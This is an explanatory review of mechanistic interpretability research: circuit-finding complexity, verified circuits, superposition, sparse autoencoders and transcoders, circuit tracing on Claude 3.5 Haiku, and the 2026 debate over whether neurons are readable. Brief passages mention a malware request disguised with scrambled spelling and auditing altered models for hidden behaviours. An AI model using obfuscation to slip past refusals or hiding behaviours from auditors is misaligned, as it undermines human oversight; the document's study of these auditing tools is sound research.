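Problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice. Programs called SAT solvers can determine whether many large logical formulas can be satisfied, although the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating queries about a single input into formulas for these solvers, and their proofs show that this is possible. The method doesn't directly work for queries about every input, because they belong to a harder class.

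Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst case is the right place to start because so little is known about trained networks. They accept that training might produce helpful structure, such as many redundant circuits for the same task, but believe the evidence so far points the other way, because existing methods find circuits that disagree with one another or stop matching the network on new inputs. This is rather weak support, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem. Barceló and colleagues are more cautious and list their focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work.

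### Proving that an input is unnecessary

A network may be more complicated than its task requires, but it can be hard to prove that any part of it is unnecessary. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied this problem for inputs rather than neurons, examining whether a fixed system could lose a sensor or a data field and still make all the same decisions.

A deletion can be proved unsafe with a single pair of cases that differ only in the deleted input and require different decisions. Proving it safe requires ruling out every such pair. Simas proved that checking a single deletion is coNP-complete when the system is described by a compact circuit that computes the score of each action, even if there are only two actions. The proof takes any logical formula and builds a system with one additional switch. When the switch is off, "accept" is always the best action. When it is on,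 "accept" is the only best action where the formula is true, and ties with "reject" where it is false. The switch can therefore be safely deleted exactly when the formula is always true, and checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

Approximate answers are also hard to compute. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can reliably distinguish systems that need only one of their inputs from systems that need all of them.

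But the check can take little computation if the system has a known structure, for example if its scores are sums of separate terms. Simas tested a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce all the tree's answers. Reproducing its answers on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations took 15 blocks. Simas did not have to run the tree on every combination, because each of the tree's 121 endpoints covers a simple range of values and a program can compare the ranges directly.

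Four of the blocks therefore look unnecessary in tests, although certain combinations make them necessary. Some of these combinations look nothing like handwriting, so whether the classifier needs the blocks depends on which inputs the user cares about. Researchers studying circuits also have to choose which inputs matter. Explaining a network's behaviour only on realistic inputs may be easier than the theorems about every input suggest.

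### Circuits that come with a guarantee

Two papers from February 2026 obtain guarantees by pursuing goals other than finding the smallest circuit. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) guarantee that a circuit's outputs stay within a chosen distance of its network's outputs on every input in some region, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, to show that the two halves stay within that distance throughout the region.

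Their basic search starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the verifier confirms that the remaining circuit still matches. This search can stop too early. In the XOR network with both inputs on, the correct output is 0. Removing h1 changes it to −2 and removing h2 changes it to 2, so a search that removes one neuron at a time keeps both, even though removing them together would leave the output at 0. Hadad and colleagues proved that the search avoids this problem if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match, and they found conditions on the guarantees that ensure this. The search then ends with a circuit that contains no smaller matching circuit, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network. A slower version of the search can find the smallest matching circuit in the network.

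Hadad and colleagues tested the method on small vision models from a competition for verifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, an ordinary search took 0.23 seconds and produced circuits of about 16 filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places). Only 46.5% of these circuits matched the network throughout the region. The verified search took about 50 minutes per circuit and kept about 19 filters, and all its circuits matched. On the other three collections of images, between 9.5% and 27.6% of the ordinary circuits matched, and the verified search took between 3 and 17 minutes. The guarantee required few additional components but thousands of times as much computing time. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

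*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different weakness. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and swapping a few examples can produce a very different circuit. Anani and colleagues run an existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random selections from the examples and keep only the components that appear in nearly all the resulting circuits. Their theorem guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the result would stay the same if up to a certain number of examples were added, removed or replaced. That number is one at their usual settings for images, though they reached 59 with larger sets of examples.

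The method works on larger networks, including the image classifier ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Because it reuses calculations, it needs only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single search. In one task for GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit used 1% of the model's connections, compared with 4% for the ordinary circuit, and both were correct on every test question.

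On ImageNet, the certified circuits for ResNet-101 kept 34% of the components and classified 95% of the images correctly, compared with 78% for the full network. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the class it was meant to recognise, which makes the improvement look more impressive than it is. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Their guarantee covers only whether the search would pick the same components again, so a stable circuit may still be larger than necessary or differ from the network on untested inputs.

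### Answers that exist but may be impossible to find

Every network has a smallest sufficient circuit for any given input, and someone with unlimited time could find it by trying every subset of neurons. If somebody proposes a circuit of 57 neurons, a researcher can check whether it gives the right output by running it once. But unless P equals NP, no method can find the smallest circuit in a feasible time for every network. Full access to the network's internals does not change this, because the theorems already assume it. Adolfi and colleagues drew this conclusion in reply to neuroscientists who hoped that artificial networks would be much easier to study than brains because nothing in them is hidden.

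Even checking an answer can be infeasible. Running a 57-neuron circuit once cannot show that no 56-neuron circuit would work. And if the circuit has to match the network on every input, every known method requires an enormous search in at least some cases. A network with just 100 on-off inputs has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible combinations of input values to check.

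## Why did single neurons seem unreadable, and what was tried instead?

In the theorems about circuits, neurons are the parts to search for. Researchers who studied trained networks had a more basic problem, because they could record everything a neuron responded to and still be unable to say what it stood for.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Early studies borrowed neuroscience's "neuron doctrine", which takes the single neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers therefore examined artificial neurons one by one, although Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with its neurons.

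The approach worked well in places. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. The weights leading into such a neuron from simpler curve detectors trace out a curve themselves, so a person can see how the neuron detects curves. The group then set the weights of some curve detectors by hand, and these behaved much like the trained ones. For this small part of the network, their explanation passed Lillicrap and Kording's test, which is whether an explanation is good enough to build the thing without training it.

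Other neurons did not make sense in this way. One, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite it as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a quality that cats and cars share (though others reinterpreted this neuron in 2026). Polysemantic neurons like this one also make the weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 pairs of meanings.

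The network seemed to mix features it could already tell apart. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds only to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

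### Five concepts in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks do this. They trained networks to compress a list of made-up concepts into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original list. Because they had invented the data, they knew exactly which concepts it contained.

In one experiment, a network had to store five concepts in two numbers. Two numbers describe a point on a plane, where only two directions can be at right angles to each other. When the concepts were often present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was usually absent, the network stored all five, with their directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

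Suppose concept 1 has the direction (1, 0), concept 2 has (0.31, 0.95), and so on round the pentagon. To store several concepts, the network adds their directions. To read a concept back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching coordinate of that concept's direction and adds the results. If only concept 1 is stored, its reading is 1, but concepts 2 and 5 each read 0.31 because their directions partly overlap with concept 1's. This false signal is called interference. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading, applying ReLU and scaling up what remains.

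| Concepts present | Stored numbers | Raw readings for concepts 1 to 5 | Corrected readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 0.95 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.59 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a concept perfectly when it is the only one present. When two neighbouring concepts are present, it recovers both too strongly. When concepts 1 and 3 are present together, it makes a more serious error, missing both and detecting concept 2, which is absent. But if each concept is present in 5% of cases, independently of the others, two or more occur together only about 2% of the time. An occasional mistake may be acceptable in exchange for representing three extra concepts.

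If the two stored numbers were the activations of two neurons, the first neuron would respond positively to concepts 1, 2 and 5, and would look as muddled as the cat-and-car neuron. A layer has only as many directions exactly at right angles to each other as it has neurons, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A large layer could therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons, with less interference than in the pentagon.

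This made superposition a plausible explanation of polysemantic neurons in large models, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their results would carry over. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network may store two concepts at right angles along the diagonals, as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere with each other.

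### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a large model stores concepts as overlapping directions, researchers should look for the directions instead of studying neurons. When the directions are known, according to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can read back any k concepts present at once needs nearly k² neurons, whereas a method that searches for the combination with the fewest concepts needs only roughly k, up to a logarithmic factor. In a trained language model, nobody knows the directions in advance, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from the model's activations.

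Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer at each token. Call one such list of activations x. The autoencoder is a small network with a single hidden layer, and its hidden units are called features. There are many more of them than there are numbers in x, often dozens of times as many. The first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

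f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, to produce an approximate copy of x:

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Gradient descent adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_d)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the total squared difference between the activations and their copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active feature. The researchers choose λ. If it is too small, the autoencoder can copy x using meaningless features, and if it is too large, the copy becomes poor. In this simple form, the decoder's directions must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some versions drop the penalty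 and keep only the most active features, such as the top 32.

Suppose the autoencoder in the pentagon example has already found the five directions and receives the point (1, 0). It can reproduce the point exactly with feature 1 at strength 1, or with features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the first option and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is the correct explanation. But when concepts 1 and 3 are both present, the stored point is exactly 0.62 times the direction of concept 2. The penalty is then 2λ for the true explanation and only 0.62λ for the false one, so even an autoencoder with the right dictionary would get this case wrong.

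After training, people label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the passages of text that activate it most strongly. When there are millions of features, they usually have another language model label them.

### Tracing how a model answers one prompt

A list of active concepts does not explain how the model gets from one to the next, so researchers use a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs a layer's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts the output from the layer's input, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the approach to an image generator, compared the two with identical architectures and found transcoders equally or slightly more accurate for the same number of active features.

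In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method built on transcoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it in detail. For one prompt, it works roughly as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, here one that levels off for strongly active features.
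2. Substitute these features for the neurons throughout the model. The result is the replacement model.
3. Run the original model on the prompt. Copy its attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce a layer's output, add the missing amount as an "error node".
4. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. An arrow from one feature to another carries a number, the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them.
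5. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
6. Test the result on the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the arithmetic simple, because the arrows into a feature then add up exactly to its input.

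In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then, together with "capital" features, to "say Austin". It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, which could not have been established from the answer alone.

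In about half the poems they examined with the method, the researchers also found features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", before Haiku began writing the rhyming line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained reader usually needed one or two hours to get the overall picture and more time to test it, so a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours. Removing unimportant nodes typically cuts the graph to a tenth of its nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the graph often still has hundreds of nodes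 and tens of thousands of arrows.

Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, it cannot explain them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which was active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. The method also failed to explain why the model refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

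The features can also be too narrow. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even more specialised features. Labels can also be wrong. The researchers could check addition features against every pair of numbers up to 99, and found that they had mislabelled several on the basis of example texts. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". A feature for refusing harmful requests can't be checked this completely.

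These gaps matter most when someone wants to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing dangerous with their method would be only modest evidence of safety, since the method could easily have missed a problem.

By June 2026, Anthropic's researchers were regularly using sparse autoencoders to investigate worrying behaviour, but the volume of output was still a problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) report that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. One remedy is to average the model's activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a chatbot gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary features mostly concerned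 digits and arithmetic. A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from (74% correct, compared with 95% for ordinary features), because averaging loses specific words.

### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers cannot read millions of features themselves, so they score them automatically. In a common test, a language model describes a feature, and then a language model uses that description to judge whether the words marked as activating the feature are marked correctly. A good score seems to show that the network uses the feature to represent something.

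In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tried this on networks that could not have learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights. Some of these versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. In many settings, the random and trained networks got similar scores, both for the descriptions of their features and for how well the autoencoder reconstructed their activations. The random versions did worse in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

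A network with random weights still turns the same word into a consistent pattern of numbers. An autoencoder can find that pattern and produce a feature accurately described as "active on the word 'serendipitous'". When Heap and colleagues gave a word new random numbers each time it appeared, the descriptions scored close to chance. The scores therefore partly measure structure in the text, which even an untrained network preserves.

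Another measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas most features in the random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something of value in trained models. They conclude that a high average score cannot show this, and that researchers should routinely run the same test on a random network.

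*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, with a trained model and a largely random dictionary. The researchers let the autoencoders' directions move only slightly from their random starting values. These autoencoders preserved the model's predictions about as well as fully trained ones, and sometimes better. Freezing the directions completely made the results only modestly worse.

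So a feature that scores well may describe the input, or fit the activations, without playing any part in the model's computation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, with claims that information is present in the activations near the bottom and claims to explain the network's computation near the top. Explaining the computation requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

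### Explaining the copy instead of the model

The Dallas experiment meets that requirement for one step in one prompt. But most of an attribution graph is untested, and the graph describes the replacement model, a second trained network, so it may not explain the original network.

The two XOR networks, one counting its inputs and the other comparing them, show how this can go wrong. Suppose researchers try to explain the counting network by training a transcoder to predict its output from its inputs, with a penalty for active features. The transcoder could learn the comparing network instead, with zero reconstruction error. The penalty would favour this wrong mechanism, because the comparing network never has more than one hidden neuron active, while the counting network has two active when both inputs are on. The researchers would then report that the original network subtracts one input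 from the other, which is true only of the transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect reconstruction could use a different mechanism from the original. In their small 18-layer test model, they tested cases where the original was right but not very confident, and the largest replacement picked the same next token in half of them. Adding error nodes makes the match exact on a given prompt, but the nodes supply whatever the replacement is missing, so the match is not evidence of a shared mechanism. A better test is to disturb both models in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew from layer to layer.

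An explanation that is easier to read can also be less accurate. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders with one set of features per layer gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. If the original model builds up the signal step by step, the shorter graph is simpler because it omits those steps.

The most direct evidence on this problem comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026), which examined 13 published transcoders for language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the transcoders' features were near-copies of single neurons in the original model. In later layers, these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity.

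The features that were not copies of neurons had a much weaker connection to the model. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two transcoders with a million features each had only about 22,000 in common, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. The researchers also compared how the original layer and the transcoder responded to tiny changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. With one training method, many of the other features also stayed close to their random starting directions, although with a second method most of those in use moved a long way.

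The remaining features may still be useful. Many detect two-word phrases, which single neurons in the same models almost never do, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases as separate concepts. They mainly tested single-layer transcoders. Their results for cross-layer transcoders, the kind used in circuit tracing, are similar but preliminary.

They also built a replacement from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a small trained correction. It reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than the transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better. Evidently, some of what the transcoders reproduced accurately made little difference to those predictions.

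## Can the neurons of large language models be read after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed a model's own neurons were too muddled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, had helped spread that belief by co-writing *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay published on 15 October 2026, he argues instead that most neurons have one main job, and that people can study a network as it is, without first training a second network to untangle it.

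One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

Some researchers had already gone back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. Cammarata's essay is instead about what neurons mean, which can remain unknown even when a circuit consists of only a few of them.

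### A neuron for V shapes

When Cammarata looked again at the images that excite the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, he noticed that a cat's face and the front of a car both have a V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

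These extra cases matter because a person who looks for a property shared by two things will usually find one. The V shape also accounts for images that have nothing to do with cats or cars, and for some animal faces that don't activate the neuron, but it still isn't a complete description. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

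*Zoom In* had a second piece of evidence, the car signal that seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If the network were storing "car" in those neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combined activity. Cammarata now says that none does. He adds that this was the only such circuit he saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another. He also reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose, such as one that cars and dogs can share. Someone who describes neurons only with nouns would mistake these for mixtures.

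In the last layer of InceptionV1, though, almost none of the neurons made sense. Cammarata blames the network's design. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to cars of every kind, while a larger network had separate neurons for many specific cars.

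This differs from the result Elhage and colleagues got with their toy networks, which packed unrelated concepts together when each was rare. The two results are compatible, because the five concepts in the toy networks' invented data were independent and had no broader category in common, unlike a saloon and a van, which are both vehicles.

Another old vision model gives less encouraging results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. If Cammarata is right about network design, newer networks should do better on this test.

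### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization. In his main example, a neuron in a language model first learned to detect the letters "iy". It then came to detect the word "diy", which contains those letters, and later also "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small and sensible, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

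Under superposition, many other combinations of unrelated concepts would have worked almost as well for the network, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings doesn't help a researcher guess the others. But if neurons grow as Cammarata describes, the other meanings are close to the first, and a researcher can find them by following the connections.

Some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things may be responding to just one. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a leading language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on random-looking strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had at last found an arbitrary combination. Then he decoded the web addresses and found words containing "pr". Translating the Bengali also suggested a connection to "pr".

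However, a chain of small steps can join almost any two ideas, as "bark" joins "dog" to "tree". A plausible chain is weak evidence unless somebody has watched the neuron pass through the intermediate steps during training. Cammarata says he retrained InceptionV1 in its original, messy form, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them spread to related ideas.

The "iy" neuron responds to two kinds of text that look nothing alike. Its well-documented history explains why they share a neuron, but predicting when it will fire still requires knowing about both.

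### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4%.

The word "pole" refers to the sign of a neuron's activation. The ReLU neurons in the XOR network can never output a negative number, but a neuron in a model like Qwen computes two weighted sums of its inputs, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies them together:

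a = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is similar to ReLU but smoother. It turns a gate of 3 into about 2.86 and a gate of −5 into about −0.03. With the gate at 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the second sum is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. With the gate at −5, the activation is close to zero in both cases. Such a neuron can fire strongly in either direction, positive or negative, and the texts that make it positive may be unrelated to those that make it negative. Cammarata counts the two directions separately.

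So 90% of poles is not the same as 90% of neurons. A neuron whose activation is positive for tax law and negative for football would count as two poles, each responding to one topic. Some neurons fire strongly in only one direction, and for them the distinction doesn't matter.

The percentage also depends on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor who looks only at the strongest activations will report one job, while one who includes weaker activations may report several. Cammarata says weak activations mostly add related things. His tools have also overcounted jobs. One listed "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron because it examined only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often signalling that the next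 word was "boat".

Cammarata checked some samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and estimates that closer to 97% of the neurons in them are not arbitrary mixtures. The samples were small, and "not an arbitrary mixture" is an easier standard to meet than "one main job". He considers all such scores a rough guide and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

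Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. Cammarata's own advice gives this objection some support. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he advises people to think of a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together, because the network treats them as similar. This approach makes a high score easier to reach, though it may well be the right way to study neurons.

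Cammarata's re-audit of an older model, GPT-2 XL, shows how much the method matters. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, an automated project there found only about 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. A sample of that size is accurate to within about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. Because the model hasn't changed since 2019, the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard, but the two audits don't show how much is due to each. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the comparison between 1.7% and 90%, which also involves two different models.

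### Testing the descriptions

A better test of whether somebody understands a neuron is what they can predict with their description of it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, came out on 10 November and makes more modest claims. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and argue that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions that a short description can cover.

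They first tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer and raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the model's probability for the correct next token. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%.

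This shows that predicting ordinary text depends mostly on the strongest activations, which are also the ones people can describe best. But the 2.9% is an average, and it would be the same if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the probability of the correct token fell to about a 330th of its former value on the other one. The experiment also doesn't test whether the 320 remaining neurons are readable, since the predictions could depend entirely on a few incomprehensible ones.

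To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model made each neuron fire and which later parts used its output. They sorted these patterns into groups, which they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

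AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in three main ways.

In the detection test, a judge model received the description and had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes this fairly easy. Few random passages mention any American state, so the description "American states" would probably do nearly as well for the Colorado neuron as "Colorado". In everyday use, most of the passages the judge picked out could also be wrong, even with the same accuracy. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out about 5,000.

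The simulation test is harder. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage they estimated any simulation could repair. A vague description would be much less likely to pass, because it would give the wrong strength or choose the wrong token. The result is the best evidence in the paper that the descriptions capture what the neurons contribute. However, the remaining 27% is substantial, and the test doesn't cover a neuron's weak activations or the errors that would build up if someone replaced thousands of neurons at once.

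In the third test, a model used each neuron's description to write new text meant to activate that neuron. Some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In those cases, the description must be right about at least one thing that activates the neuron, but a description of a Colorado neuron would pass whether or not it also mentioned tornadoes.

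### What a neuron adds to the model

All three tests are mainly about what makes a neuron fire. A neuron's effect on the rest of the model is simpler in one way, because the neuron always adds the same list of numbers, its output vector, multiplied by its current activation. It adds this to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, used this to reconsider the case against neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like another cat-and-car neuron, and an automated description of when it fires does not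 mention the name.

They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In the pentagon network of five concepts, the first number raises the readings of three concepts every time it is positive. Language models seem to have much less of this kind of overlap than the toy network. This does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, however, because a neuron could add one concept at a time and still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

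Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. If so, a researcher who has worked out what a neuron adds does not need to reinterpret it for each later layer.

Facts were harder to trace to individual neurons. To make a model get a fact wrong, the researchers usually had to change many neurons, which generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Knowledge of who wrote a book, for instance, might depend on neurons for the author's name, the genre and the period. Such a fact would still be readable, even though no single neuron could be switched off to remove it. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons also helped an auditor to find hidden behaviours in altered models.

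A model could have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models without spare capacity overlap concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Overlap is more necessary in the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons all add to a list of only 1,600 numbers per token, so their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors thinks that overlap in the neurons as well would create so much interference that correcting it would probably not be worthwhile.

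This argument rests on toy models and one method of counting a model's components, not on direct measurement. It would explain how the toy-network results and the new findings could both be right. The pentagon network stored concepts and read them back, much as the residual stream does, whereas neurons do the computation in between.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

Goodfire's figures on how few activations matter came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a small independent group, covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group kept Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it.

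In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
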